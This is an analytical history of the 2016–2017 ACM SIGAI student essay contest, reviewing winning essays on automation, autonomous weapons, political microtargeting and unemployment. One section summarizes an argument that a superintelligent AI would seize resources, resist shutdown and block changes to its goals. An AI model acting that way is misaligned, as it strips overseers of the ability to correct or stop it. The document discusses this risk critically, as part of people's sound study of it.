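# The ACM SIGAI Student Essay Contest on the Responsible Use of AI

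## How the contest began and how it was judged, 2016–2017

The ACM SIGAI Student Essay Contest on the Responsible Use of AI Technologies was a competition for student essays on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. The Association for Computing Machinery's Special Interest Group on Artificial Intelligence (ACM SIGAI) announced it in December 2016 and named eight winners in July 2017. The group held a second round under changed rules in 2018 and 2019.

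The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, is a society of computing researchers, teachers and professionals. At the time of the contest it had about 100,000 members, more than half of them outside the United States. Members can join special interest groups on particular subjects, including SIGAI, the group for AI. SIGAI began in 1966 as SIGART and now has more than a thousand members. In *From SIGART to SIGAI*, Gil, Das and Epstein proposed the current acronym because ACM's officials agreed that the old one did not readily bring AI to mind. The group sponsors conferences, gives awards and helps students pay for travel to meetings.

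SIGAI's quarterly newsletter, *AI Matters*, began in August 2014 with ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters, Volume 1, Issue 1* (2014). It is free to read on the group's website and usually carries interviews with researchers, conference news, teaching columns and summaries of doctoral theses. SIGAI also emails it to members, and ACM's Digital Library keeps the back issues, according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters* (2026).

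### Why SIGAI asked students in late 2016

ACM SIGAI (2016) posted the call for essays on the newsletter's blog on 4 December 2016. It explained that AI was constantly in the news, that governments and other bodies were trying to steer the technology toward the public good, and that the future was uncertain. It listed five headlines of the kind that a Google search for "Artificial Intelligence" then returned. One contrasted Facebook's praise of AI with the threat to jobs. The others were about the merits of robots as investment advisers, robots that can both kill and deliver beer, AI's growing usefulness to criminals, and whether a driverless car should hit a pedestrian to save its owner.

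The background reading began with two reports published only months before: *Preparing for the Future of AI*, from the Obama White House, and *AI and Life in 2030*, from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100). SIGAI added an Oxford project on a code of ethics for AI and the papers of two workshops held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2015 and 2016.

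In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public how to prepare for AI, and SIGAI sent in a response. Koenig, Das and colleagues (2017), in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*, list this among several similar steps between July 2016 and June 2017. SIGAI created two posts for ethics officers and began to take part in ACM's US Public Policy Council, which informs Congress, the administration and the courts about computing. It also joined an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems run by the IEEE, the engineers' society, which aimed to have every technologist trained to put ethics first in design. ACM SIGAI's newsletter introduced a regular column on AI policy in *AI Matters, Volume 3, Issue 1* (2017).

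Nicholas Mattei of IBM, one of the new ethics officers, organized the contest with Albert Jiang of Trinity University. Koenig and colleagues count it among the group's responses to events, apart from its routine activities. They also list it among the plans for the coming year, as a way to reach more students. Only members could enter, but the contest would have been a poor membership drive, since a student paid 11 dollars to join and SIGAI would have needed 228 new members to cover the 2,500 dollars it had set aside for cash prizes.

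### What the call asked

Entrants had to identify what they saw as the one or two "most pressing ethical, social or regulatory issues with respect to AI technologies" and the "position or steps" that "governments, industries or organizations (including ACM SIGAI)" could take "to address these issues or shape the discussions on them". They had to support both answers with evidence.

The second question is about institutions, and so was the judging standard, which required a winning essay to show convincingly what governments, industries or organizations could do. SIGAI did not ask what an individual researcher owes to the public, whether an engineer should refuse certain work, or what a student should do on finding that a supervisor's project has a military use. The omission is a little odd, because the IEEE initiative SIGAI had just joined was directed at individual technologists, and a code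 of ethics, the subject of the Oxford project on the reading list, normally binds practitioners individually. An entrant could still have raised personal duties indirectly, for example by urging ACM to impose them on its members. But if the winning essays contain little about these duties, the wording of the question is enough to explain it, and their absence is not evidence that students thought the matter unimportant.

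SIGAI also defined "pressing" as "of current concern". Students worried about job losses or armed drones could meet that test by citing the news, but those worried about machines far more capable than any in 2017 first had to explain why this was a current concern.

The headlines in the prompt may also have influenced the students' choice of topics. Two of the eight winning titles are about weapons and one is about unemployment, and both subjects appear among the five headlines. But SIGAI and the students may have been following the same news.

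### Rules and publicity

Only student members of SIGAI could enter, but students could join just before submitting and did not have to belong to ACM. (By contrast, SIGAI had recently introduced a three-month wait for new student members seeking travel money.) Students could write an essay together, but each could be an author of only one. Essays could be no longer than 5,000 words and had to cite all their sources. SIGAI asked for entrants' own informed opinions, not summaries of other people's. Entrants also had to certify that they had followed ACM's policies on plagiarism and authorship and that they would transfer the copyright of a winning essay to ACM.

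The original deadline was 1 March 2017. SIGAI later moved it to 31 March, without giving a reason.

The call appeared on SIGAI's own blog and, in a shorter version, on the blog of *XRDS*, ACM's magazine for students. The XRDS post, *$500 prize money at the ACM SIGAI Student Essay Contest*, opens with the prize and the chance to talk to well-known researchers rather than with the ethics. In the Netherlands, the ILLC, a research institute at the University of Amsterdam, passed the call on in *ACM SIGAI Student Essay Contest on the Responsible Use of AI Technologies*. SIGAI had said it wanted input from students worldwide, and the Amsterdam notice shows that the call reached at least some readers outside the United States, though not how many of them entered.

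### The judges and the prizes

The judges assessed essays on depth of insight, creativity, technical merit and novelty of argument. SIGAI did not publish the weight of each criterion. The novelty criterion would have favored essays that made a new argument about a common worry or chose a less common one.

According to Mattei in *Winners of the ACM SIGAI Student Essay Contest*, ten people read the entries, and at least three of them scored each essay. Six worked at universities: Sanmay Das (Washington University in St. Louis), Judy Goldsmith (Kentucky), H. V. Jagadish and Benjamin Kuipers (both Michigan), Albert Jiang (Trinity) and Sven Koenig (Southern California). Three worked at IBM Research: Mattei, Alexandra Olteanu and Francesca Rossi. The tenth, Rosemary Paradis, worked at the defense company Lockheed Martin. Six of the ten were also SIGAI officers.

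Mattei describes all ten judges as AI experts, which suited them well enough to assessing "technical merit" but less well to the rest of the job. The essays dealt with the law of war, labor markets, political advertising and sex, and the panel had no specialist in any of these to catch a weak argument. Having three judges read each essay independently protected entrants against one judge's whim, but did little to make up for expertise that all the judges lacked.

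The contest offered ten prizes: five awards of 500 dollars, which SIGAI funded itself, and five 45-minute Skype conversations with researchers. The researchers were Murray Campbell of IBM, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, Peter Norvig of Google, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Three of the five held senior posts at companies that were building AI, so a student who had written about what industry ought to do could make the case to someone able to act on it.

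Each winning essay earned one prize. The winners chose in a random order set beforehand, each picking either cash or one of the remaining conversations. There were eight winners and five prizes of each kind, so at least three winners must have received a conversation and at least three must have received cash.

The newsletter's editors, Eric Eaton and Amy McGovern, quoted two unnamed winners in ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters, Volume 3, Issue 3* (2017). One called a talk with Horvitz "an absolutely phenomenal conversation". The other talked with Norvig about autonomous weapons, automation and jobs, and AI tools to help programmers, and found it "very inspiring". These are thank-you notes that the organizers chose to print, so they are weak evidence of how valuable the talks were to the winners as a group. The second note does at least show that the contest's subjects came up.

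### The winners

Mattei listed the eight winners alphabetically and did not rank them. *AI Matters* printed four of the essays in its summer 2017 issue, where they took up 35 of the 64 pages, and the others in its winter 2018 issue (Volume 3, Issue 4). The table gives the titles as printed, with page numbers from the *AI Matters, Volume 3* listing in dblp, a bibliographic database for computer science.

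| Winner | Title as printed | Issue and pages |
|---|---|---|
| Bandy, Jack | Automation Moderation: Finding Symbiosis with Anti-Human Technology | 3(4), 59–62 |
| Blass, Joseph A. | You, Me, or Us (the subtitle concerns how autonomous systems should balance what individuals and societies need morally) | 3(4), 44–51 |
| Prediger, Lukas | On the Importance of Monitoring and Directing Progress in AI | 3(3), 30–38 |
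| Rahtz, Matthew | Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle? | 3(3), 39–46 |
| Su, Grace | Unemployment in the AI Age | 3(4), 35–43 |
| Verdiesen, Ilse | How Do We Ensure That We Remain In Control of Our Autonomous Weapons? | 3(3), 47–55 |
| Wagner, Christian | Sexbots: The Ethical Ramifications of Social Robotics' Dark Side | 3(4), 52–58 |
| Wilson, Dennis G. | The Ethics of Automated Behavioral Microtargeting | 3(3), 56–64 |

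Two titles changed between the announcement and the newsletter, and Rahtz's gained a question mark. Prediger's had been "On Monitoring and Directing Progress in AI", and the printed version only adds emphasis. Wilson's had been "The Ethics of Big Data and Psychographics", where psychographics means sorting people by personality and attitude. The new title is narrower and refers to choosing messages for individuals based on a personality profile inferred from their data. If authors could revise their titles after winning, they may also have revised their texts, so the printed essays may not match word for word what the judges scored.

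In their annual report, printed in ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters, Volume 4, Issue 3* (2018), SIGAI's officers wrote that at least one of the eight essays had been accessed more than 2,000 times. They did not name the essay, and their figure includes everyone who opened the PDF of the whole issue, so far fewer people may have read the essay itself.

### How many students entered

SIGAI appears never to have published the number of entries. Mattei gave no figure when announcing the winners, nor did Koenig and colleagues in that year's report, and the following year's report mentions only the eight winning essays. That later report includes submission counts for the first conference on AI, ethics and society, which SIGAI helped to found. The conference received 162 submissions, and its doctoral program received more than 60.

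I can only guess how many essays were entered, but the evidence suggests dozens at most. The call offered ten prizes, and SIGAI reserved the right to withhold some if too few good essays came in. It named eight winners, most likely because the judges ran out of essays they thought good enough, though SIGAI did not say so. The judges' workload also suggests a small field. A hundred entries with three readings each would have meant thirty essays per judge, or up to 150,000 words, which is a lot to ask of people with other jobs. The extra month before the deadline may be a sign of a slow start, but organizers extend deadlines for many reasons.

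Without the number of entries, we can't tell how representative the eight winning essays were. They would be most of what students sent in if there were twelve entries, but only four percent if there were two hundred, and selected partly for being unusual. Without the losing titles, we also can't tell whether weapons, the subject of two winning essays, was a popular topic or just happened to produce two good pieces. A list of all the valid submissions, with their titles and the authors' affiliations, would have answered most of these questions. A reader who commented under Mattei's announcement asked SIGAI to publish one as an encouragement to those who had taken part.

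## Essays on weapons and on long-term risk

Between them, three of the four winning essays in the summer 2017 issue of AI Matters cover how fast AI will change society, whether people could control machines far more capable than themselves, and what to do about weapons that choose their own targets. Lukas Prediger, a master's student in computer science at RWTH Aachen in Germany, wrote about the first two subjects. Matthew Rahtz, a master's student in Zürich, touched on all three. Ilse Verdiesen, a major in the Dutch armed forces who had recently earned a master's degree from Delft, wrote only about weapons.

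### How fast the change will come

Prediger starts from the premise that societies adapt slowly. A new technology usually takes several years, and sometimes generations, to become ordinary, especially if it does not benefit everyone equally. Nobody can predict its effects well, so regulators correct the rules as they see what happens. Until they catch up, others can exploit gaps in the rules. The faster AI causes disruptions, the less time regulators have to respond, and the more likely and severe disorder becomes.

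Jobs are the main example. If machines take over work gradually, people who lose their jobs have time to retrain, and those still employed can support them meanwhile. But if waves of automation come close together, many people lose their work at once, and machines may also take the new jobs before anyone has learned to do them.

Prediger therefore wants researchers to measure and forecast AI progress. With a forecast, society could prepare for a disruptive change or delay it "just enough to allow for a more gradual transition". He concedes that nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain. Ray Kurzweil had forecast AI by extending past trends in computing power, but some of his milestones were already late. Prediger suggests working out several scenarios in detail and refining them as evidence comes in.

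The argument depends on how fast AI and society each change, and society's speed is at least as hard to measure. Prediger cites evidence that people were adopting new technology ever faster, but doubts that the pattern for smartphones will hold for more disruptive changes. The proposal to delay is the least developed part of the essay, because Prediger does not explain who would order a delay or how one country could hold back while others continued. He says that policy needs global coordination and compares the problem to climate change, where he admits the record is disheartening.

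Measuring how fast AI itself is advancing is also difficult. In 2026 researchers still rely heavily on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that such scores may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. If the best score rises from 40 to 60 percent in one year and from 60 to 80 in the next, the second 20-point gain may be a much bigger advance in ability than the first, so researchers can't tell from the scores whether progress is speeding up. The evaluation group METR uses a scale with a real unit, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Researchers can use this scale to estimate speed, though mostly for software tasks, and it doesn't measure how fast society adjusts.

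Rahtz expected change to be slow, at least for jobs. He had planned to name unemployment as the most pressing issue, as another winner, Grace Su, did, but changed his mind while reading about how hard it is to make a machine reliable. The usual reassurances did not persuade him, because he thought new jobs may not suit the people who lost the old ones and the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide now that software spreads over the internet. In 2015 a lone hacker took about a month to build a self-driving car that could roughly match the companies' demonstrations. Tesla replied that getting a machine learning system "99% correct" is relatively easy, but reaching 99.9999% is vastly harder.

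A system that is 99% correct makes one error in a hundred judgments, and one that is 99.9999% correct makes one in a million. Going from the first to the second means cutting the error rate tenfold four times, while going from always wrong to 99% correct takes only two such cuts. So even if each cut were equally hard, the 99% system would be only a third of the way to 99.9999%. Tesla did not define a single judgment, but if a car made ten a second, it would make an error about every ten seconds at 99% and about every 28 hours at 99.9999%.

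Rahtz treats this as a case of the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that the first 80 percent of the results takes 20 percent of the effort. He predicted that trucks would drive themselves in good conditions long before they could do without a person in the cab for bad ones. The United States had 1.6 million long-haul truck drivers, who would see the change coming.

The record of driverless vehicles so far largely supports his view. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had extended it to several other American cities by 2025. Trucks took longer. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

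But slow progress in reliability does not guarantee a gradual loss of jobs. A truck that is almost reliable enough still needs its driver, so years of improvement may eliminate no jobs. Once the software is good enough, a company can copy it to every suitable truck it owns. Rahtz uses the speed at which software spreads to reject the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, but he never reconciles that speed with his claim that the change will be gradual. His claim that workers will get advance warning is more convincing.

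He also expected the same pattern in many industries, though he examined only driving. Driving needs extreme reliability because a mistake can kill. A clumsy translation or a faulty first draft may waste only a few minutes of someone's time, so an employer can use a machine for such work long before it is 99.9999% reliable.

### Superintelligence and the reputation of those who study it

Prediger sees no reason in principle why a machine could not match human intelligence, and thinks the incentives are strong enough that someone will build such a machine. Faster hardware would then let it think much faster than a person, even if it thought no better. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* both Prediger and Rahtz draw on, calls such a system a speed superintelligence.

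Prediger argues that the danger from such a machine comes from instrumental goals, which are useful steps toward almost any final goal. A machine built to prove theorems, for example, can prove more of them with more computers and none if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources, keep itself running and stop people from changing its goal. If it could also outcompete humanity, people could not control it by force, so its makers would have to build concern for human values into its goal beforehand. Prediger calls this the control problem. He thinks research should not wait, because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or how hard the problem is.

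Prediger used that last step to make a distant danger fit a contest about the "most pressing" issues. It is a good step because it doesn't require superintelligence to be near. The argument about instrumental goals is more open to challenge. It assumes a machine that pursues its goal without limit, but a machine that does a limited task and then stops has much less use for extra resources. Prediger does not discuss that possibility. He lists critics' claims that superintelligence is impossible, harmless or too distant to matter, and says only that his earlier arguments leave him unconvinced.

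Prediger's objections to a popular solution, letting the machine learn human values from what people do and write, are more original. Aylin Caliskan-Islam, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found in 2016 that programs that learn word associations from ordinary text also pick up the prejudices in it. A machine that learned values this way might do the same, and in a superintelligence the prejudices could be impossible to correct. Prediger adds that people dominate weaker animals and sometimes kill them for sport, behavior no one would want a stronger being to learn. He also borrows from Thomas Hobbes the idea that societies stay peaceful because no individual can overpower everyone else. That check would not restrain a superintelligence, or perhaps a few people with sole access to powerful AI, which is one reason he wants access to be equal.

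The finding about word associations shows what a program can absorb, not what it will try to bring about. A machine could learn both that people are prejudiced and that many of them wish they were not. But this would be hard to learn from behavior alone, because different motives can lead to the same actions. A manager who hires only men may prefer men, or may want the best staff and misjudge women, and the hiring record would be the same either way. Prediger's objection is therefore strong against a machine that infers values only from what people do, but weaker against one that also considers what they would want on reflection. His suggestion that humanity may first have to resolve its conflicting values could postpone the project forever.

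Rahtz agreed that long-term risk deserved research but thought the urgent problem was the field's reputation. He believed that AI with superhuman ability across many tasks was a long way off, so he thought the field's growth rate mattered more than its current size. Bostrom's book had led to public warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and the press had added references to the Terminator. Some AI researchers became defensive. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, dismissed talk of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions as "absurd". In January 2017 JASON, a group that advises the US Defense Department, called claims of existential threats "at best uninformed" because it saw no sign of a revolution in general AI. Rahtz replied that the worry had never depended on such a revolution being close.

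He feared that a field with a reputation for silliness would struggle to recruit. Worse, the engineers building AI might become hostile and refuse to consider safer methods. The evidence for this is a few quotations and a story from a conference on beneficial AI held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. A postdoc had hidden an interest in AI safety from a professor, who was secretly working on it too. The story reached Rahtz through a participant's account of someone else's talk. It suggests that a taboo existed, but not how common it was. (Rahtz also writes that the conference agreed on 29 principles. The published list has 23.)

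To make the subject respectable, Rahtz proposed more grants, more meetings like Asilomar, and university courses on the wider context of AI, perhaps taught through science fiction. The idea of teaching through science fiction comes from a paper by Emanuelle Burton and two of the contest's judges, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei. The subject's reputation did improve, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It is hard to tell whether grants and courses had much to do with that.

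### Banning autonomous weapons or designing them better

Prediger ends his essay by conceding that military AI might be more pressing than any issue he discusses. Rahtz researched weapons only for completeness but came to think they were perhaps the most urgent problem. He defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can decide to kill without explicit human approval. This definition includes land mines and the automated sentry guns on the border between North and South Korea, but not drones whose remote pilots decide when to fire.

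Rahtz gives arguments for and against autonomous weapons. They put fewer soldiers at risk, which may make governments readier to fight, and they may fail to tell civilians from combatants. But the roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested that a machine programmed with the laws of war might behave better than a soldier under stress. Rahtz mainly argues that autonomous weapons should be banned before an arms race begins. Once one country deploys sophisticated ones, he says, its rivals will feel they must too. Competition will then make the weapons better and cheaper, and they will spread until some reach people who want to massacre or oppress. He quotes a warning by Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh about cheap "micro-robots" that one person could use to kill thousands or millions anonymously.

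This argument works even if Arkin is right, because it does not depend on weapons malfunctioning. But it assumes that the weapons would become cheap because of military competition. If ordinary drones, phone cameras and free software would make them cheap anyway, a ban on military development would prevent less. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so inspectors could not count autonomous weapons as they count missiles.

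It may also be too late to act before the race starts. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing use of autonomous weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon and other wars. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), gives a more cautious account, citing activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but are not yet in widespread use.

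Verdiesen thought that large-scale military use of AI already seemed unavoidable. She asked how to build autonomous weapons so that people stay in control, which she took to mean that a weapon's actions are intentional and follow human plans. She proposed value-sensitive design, a three-phase method for considering human values throughout the design of a technology.

In the conceptual phase, designers list the people who will use a technology or be affected by it, and the values at stake. For weapons, Verdiesen names the armed forces and government as users, and residents of war zones, the general public, engineers, campaign groups and the UN as others affected. She takes values such as human life, dignity, security and accountability from the literature, along with the legal principles of proportionality (an attack must not do excessive damage) and discrimination (attackers must tell combatants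 from everyone else).

The empirical phase is meant to find out how those people would experience the technology, and Verdiesen sketches a scenario for it. A military convoy is taking food to a refugee camp in Turkey, near the Syrian border, with an armed autonomous drone overhead. The drone detects a vehicle approaching fast from behind a mountain range, less than a minute from the convoy. It detects four people carrying large objects shaped like weapons and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks, and all four die.

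Verdiesen ran no experiment, as she acknowledges, so the reactions she describes are guesses. Soldiers in the convoy would think of security, and politicians would think of responsibility. Local people who might be related to the dead would think of accountability and human life. Aid workers might call for an outside investigation, especially if residents said that the four had just been driving by. She then picks accountability for the last phase because the literature mentions it most and it is one of the principles she began with. Both reasons were available before the scenario, so the empirical phase contributes very little to the design.

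In the technical phase, Verdiesen translates accountability into two norms, that the weapon's decisions should be transparent and that people should have insight into its algorithm, and then turns these into design requirements. For transparency, the weapon should display its decision tree and the variables it weighed, such as the expected collateral damage of different attacks. It should also provide sensor images to show that it distinguished combatants from civilians. For insight, it should have a screen that shows the algorithm in readable form and a way to download any changes made by machine learning, so that an independent body such as a UN war tribunal could study them.

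These features would help an investigator, but they come too late to control the attack. None of them requires a person to approve the strike, limits where the drone may search for targets, or lets anyone call it off. If an attack proves unjustified, Verdiesen wants engineers to change the design so that it cannot happen again, but that would not help the four people in the car. A commander who expects a tribunal to read the records may well set stricter limits before launch. Those limits would help control the attack, but they would come from the commander's caution, not from the essay's requirements.

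The decision tree also has a technical problem. In a decision tree, a program answers a series of simple questions, and a reader can follow the path to the result. A neural network, the usual tool for recognizing objects in images, combines its inputs using many learned numbers and has no such path. Engineers could put readable rules around the network, such as "attack only if the objects are weapons", but those rules would not explain why the network classified the objects as weapons. They could instead build a simpler tree that imitates the network, but it might be wrong in the unusual cases that a tribunal would care about. Downloading the changes would mostly yield more numbers. Verdiesen mentions a Kalashnikov combat module that uses neural networks, so the problem was already practical. The sensor images would still be useful, because investigators could judge for themselves what the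 objects were.

Rahtz's argument for a ban would hold even if every weapon met Verdiesen's requirements, because a black-market buyer could remove the recorder, and a weapon whose decisions can be fully explained can still start an arms race. One practical advantage of Verdiesen's approach is that a single defense ministry could write the requirements into its next contract without waiting for its rivals to agree. A treaty could also combine the two approaches by banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the design or use of others.

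Rahtz thought securing a ban might be the simplest of the problems he raised. At the end of 2016, after three years of discussion, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to set up a group of experts. He believed much of the work was done and the remaining task was to keep attention on the issue. Organizations could endorse the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and bodies such as ACM could encourage their members to press national representatives.

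Almost ten years later there is no treaty. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News describes as a first step toward treaty talks (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention's members met again in Geneva in November. According to Deen, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Seven countries proposed opening negotiations, and by the middle of the week the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

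The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the last night of the meeting from the perspective of the treaty's supporters. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an agreement that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. ABC News reports that the meeting ended on 21 November with a plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking anything stronger.

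Rahtz was right to worry that the negotiations would move too slowly. Supporters of a treaty had a majority, but the consensus rule blocked them, and drawing more attention through letters and public talks would not have changed that rule. Løvold concludes that supporters will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. One possibility is the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto and 163 states have backed a resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But a treaty negotiated there would bind only the countries that joined it, and a ban without Russia and the United States would leave two of the main competitors free to continue the arms race.

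## Essays on politics, work and personal life

Dennis Wilson, a doctoral student in Toulouse, wrote about political campaigns. The remaining four winners wrote about unemployment, the moral choices of autonomous systems, sex robots, and automation that weakens human abilities.

### Political messages matched to personality

Wilson looked for the most pressing harm that AI was already causing. Self-driving cars had killed one person by Wilson's count, and governments were already dealing with high-speed trading. Politics seemed more urgent to Wilson after Britain's vote to leave the European Union and the election of Donald Trump.

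In *The Ethics of Automated Behavioral Microtargeting*, Wilson (2017) describes a danger that develops in steps. A company infers people's traits from what they do online, then shows each person the version of a message that suits those traits. Automated accounts, or bots, like and repeat the message so that it looks popular. They also link similar people, until each group hears little except its own opinions and rumors spread easily.

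For the first step Wilson relies on a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, who used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man picked at random, their model had an 88% chance of giving the gay man the higher score, compared with 50% for guessing. This is not the same as labeling 88% of men correctly. The equivalent figures were 95% for telling Black from white Americans and 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans.

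The difference is large when one group is small. Suppose that 40 men in a thousand are gay. A model with a score of 88% might correctly flag about 80% of them and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. It would flag 32 gay men and 192 straight men, so six out of seven flagged men would be straight. An advertiser could tolerate those errors, because the flagged group would still contain gay men at more than three times the usual rate. A government that punishes homosexuality could use the same list to do great harm, including to the straight men on it.

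Personality matters more for Wilson's argument, and the model predicted it much less accurately. Its estimates of the five standard personality traits correlated at only 0.29 to 0.43 with the volunteers' questionnaire results, so Likes explained less than a fifth of the variation in any of them. Personality questionnaires are also imprecise, which partly explains the low correlations. Even so, Wilson is too generous in crediting these estimates with "a high degree of certainty".

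Wilson cites no source for the claim that matching ads to personality can attract up to 63% more clicks. Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues published experiments in November 2017 in which matching attracted at most 40% more. In one experiment, about 3.1 million people saw an ad for cosmetics, some 10,000 clicked and 390 bought something. At that rate, even 63% more clicks would mean about two extra clicks per thousand viewers. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software had influenced who saw which ad, so the groups may have differed from the start.

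Wilson's main case is Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked for Ted Cruz's and then Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaigns. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, called behavioral microtargeting "our secret sauce". Wilson writes that the firm used microtargeting in both campaigns, but *The New York Times* reported in March 2017 that executives conceded they had not used personality profiles for Trump. In March 2018 journalists revealed that the firm had obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. About 300,000 people had installed the quiz app, but it also collected data on their friends, and Facebook estimated the total at up to 87 million people.

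The scandal supports Wilson's complaint about privacy better than the one about manipulation. Wilson says the use of the firm's methods is the concern, whether or not they influenced the result. That is reasonable for privacy, since a firm that takes people's data without consent wrongs them even if it learns nothing useful. But a campaign has manipulated voters only if its messages influenced them.

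The evidence on bots has a similar gap. Wilson cites an estimate by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara that about 400,000 bots posted some 3.8 million tweets about the 2016 election, roughly a fifth of the conversation. Bessi and Ferrara extrapolated those figures from the 50,000 most active accounts, using software that estimates whether an account is automated. The total averages fewer than ten tweets per bot over about five weeks. Wilson also writes that pro-Trump bot activity outnumbered pro-Clinton activity five to one by the time of the final results, but cites a paper on the first presidential debate, six weeks before the vote. As evidence that apparent popularity changes behavior, Wilson uses an experiment in which people were more willing to take a risky gamble if strangers had chosen it, but voters with settled loyalties may be much harder to sway.

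The last step, isolation, is the weakest. Wilson says that 64% of people who get news from a social network rely solely on that site for news. The Pew Research Center survey behind that figure had found only that they used one *social* site for news, and they could still watch television or read a newspaper. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues later cut like-minded content by about a third in the feeds of more than 23,000 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election, and found no measurable change in political attitudes. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, but the result counts against the idea that the feed itself causes most of the damage.

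Wilson wants governments to give people control over their data, pay for research free of corporate influence and require clear labels on advertisements. Wilson says companies should mark bots plainly, as the messaging service Slack does, and let users analyze their own data the way advertisers do. They should also think hard about the number they tell an AI to maximize. Academics should build public tools such as BotOrNot, which estimates whether a Twitter account is a bot, and stay independent enough to judge how companies and governments use AI.

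Labels suit bots that simulate agreement, because those bots depend on passing for people. Labels on ads do less, because voters learn from them that someone paid for the message but not that their neighbors are seeing a different one. European Union rules that took full effect in October 2025 go further. They require political advertisers to disclose whether they target an ad and to get explicit consent to use personal data for targeting. Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU instead of complying.

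In 2017, human analysts still studied the profiles and designed the messages and bots. Wilson warned that AI would eventually do both jobs, and large language models now can. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without it, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage.

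That comparison is between a machine and people, so it does not isolate the effect of the profile. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalization on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by comparing AI systems with and without personal information. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Personalization moved opinions by less than one additional percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructing it how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

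Wilson was therefore right that one system would do both jobs, but seems to have overestimated how much the profile matters. A campaign can apparently get most of the effect by giving every voter the same chatbot, trained to argue well. This needs no private data, so the data rights that Wilson proposes would not prevent it. However, both experiments paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

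### Unemployment

Grace Su's *Unemployment in the AI age* (2018) begins with Voltaire's remark that work saves people from "boredom, vice, and need". Su argues that work is essential to the meaning of life, and that for many people work means a job. Su predicts that AI will soon be able to do many of those jobs, and that the resulting unemployment will cause serious unrest before society can address AI's ethical problems. Su therefore considers unemployment the most pressing social issue.

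This argument depends heavily on the word "soon". Rahtz expected job losses to be gradual. Su's sources show how little had happened by early 2017. One is a news story about a Japanese insurer replacing 34 employees with AI, and another is an article warning that autonomous vehicles could eliminate five million American jobs.

Earlier forecasts of this kind had failed. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes a 1980 *Time* cover showing a robot strangling workers. American unemployment neared 10% soon afterward but halved by the end of the decade, and the fear receded until the crash of 2008 revived it. *The AI Debate We Need* (Mahroum, 2018) quotes the economist Bradford DeLong as saying that technological progress in a market economy has directly impoverished unskilled workers in "relatively few cases".

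Su was writing when American unemployment was below 5%, so a bad labor market does not explain the worry about machines, even if people perhaps blame them for job losses caused by recessions. ACM SIGAI's blog may have encouraged the worry. Its post *AI and Future Employment* (2017), on which jobs software would leave to people, appeared while the contest was open. The historical record is also weaker evidence about AI than about looms or assembly robots. Displaced workers found new jobs because machines still could not do many things, and AI that learns new tasks quickly could take over some of the new jobs too.

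Voltaire's three evils also call for different remedies. Mahroum discusses a tax on robots, which could pay for benefits that relieve need but not boredom. If Su is right that work gives life its meaning, even generous benefits would leave people worse off. Skidelsky (2019), in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, disputes that premise. He complains that the automation debate rarely looks beyond work, and recalls Bertrand Russell's cheerful view of idleness in a 1932 essay. People may dread a life without work mainly because earning a living has always been humanity's main occupation. Still, someone who loses a job at 50 cannot wait for the culture to change, and the unrest Su predicts could come before it does.

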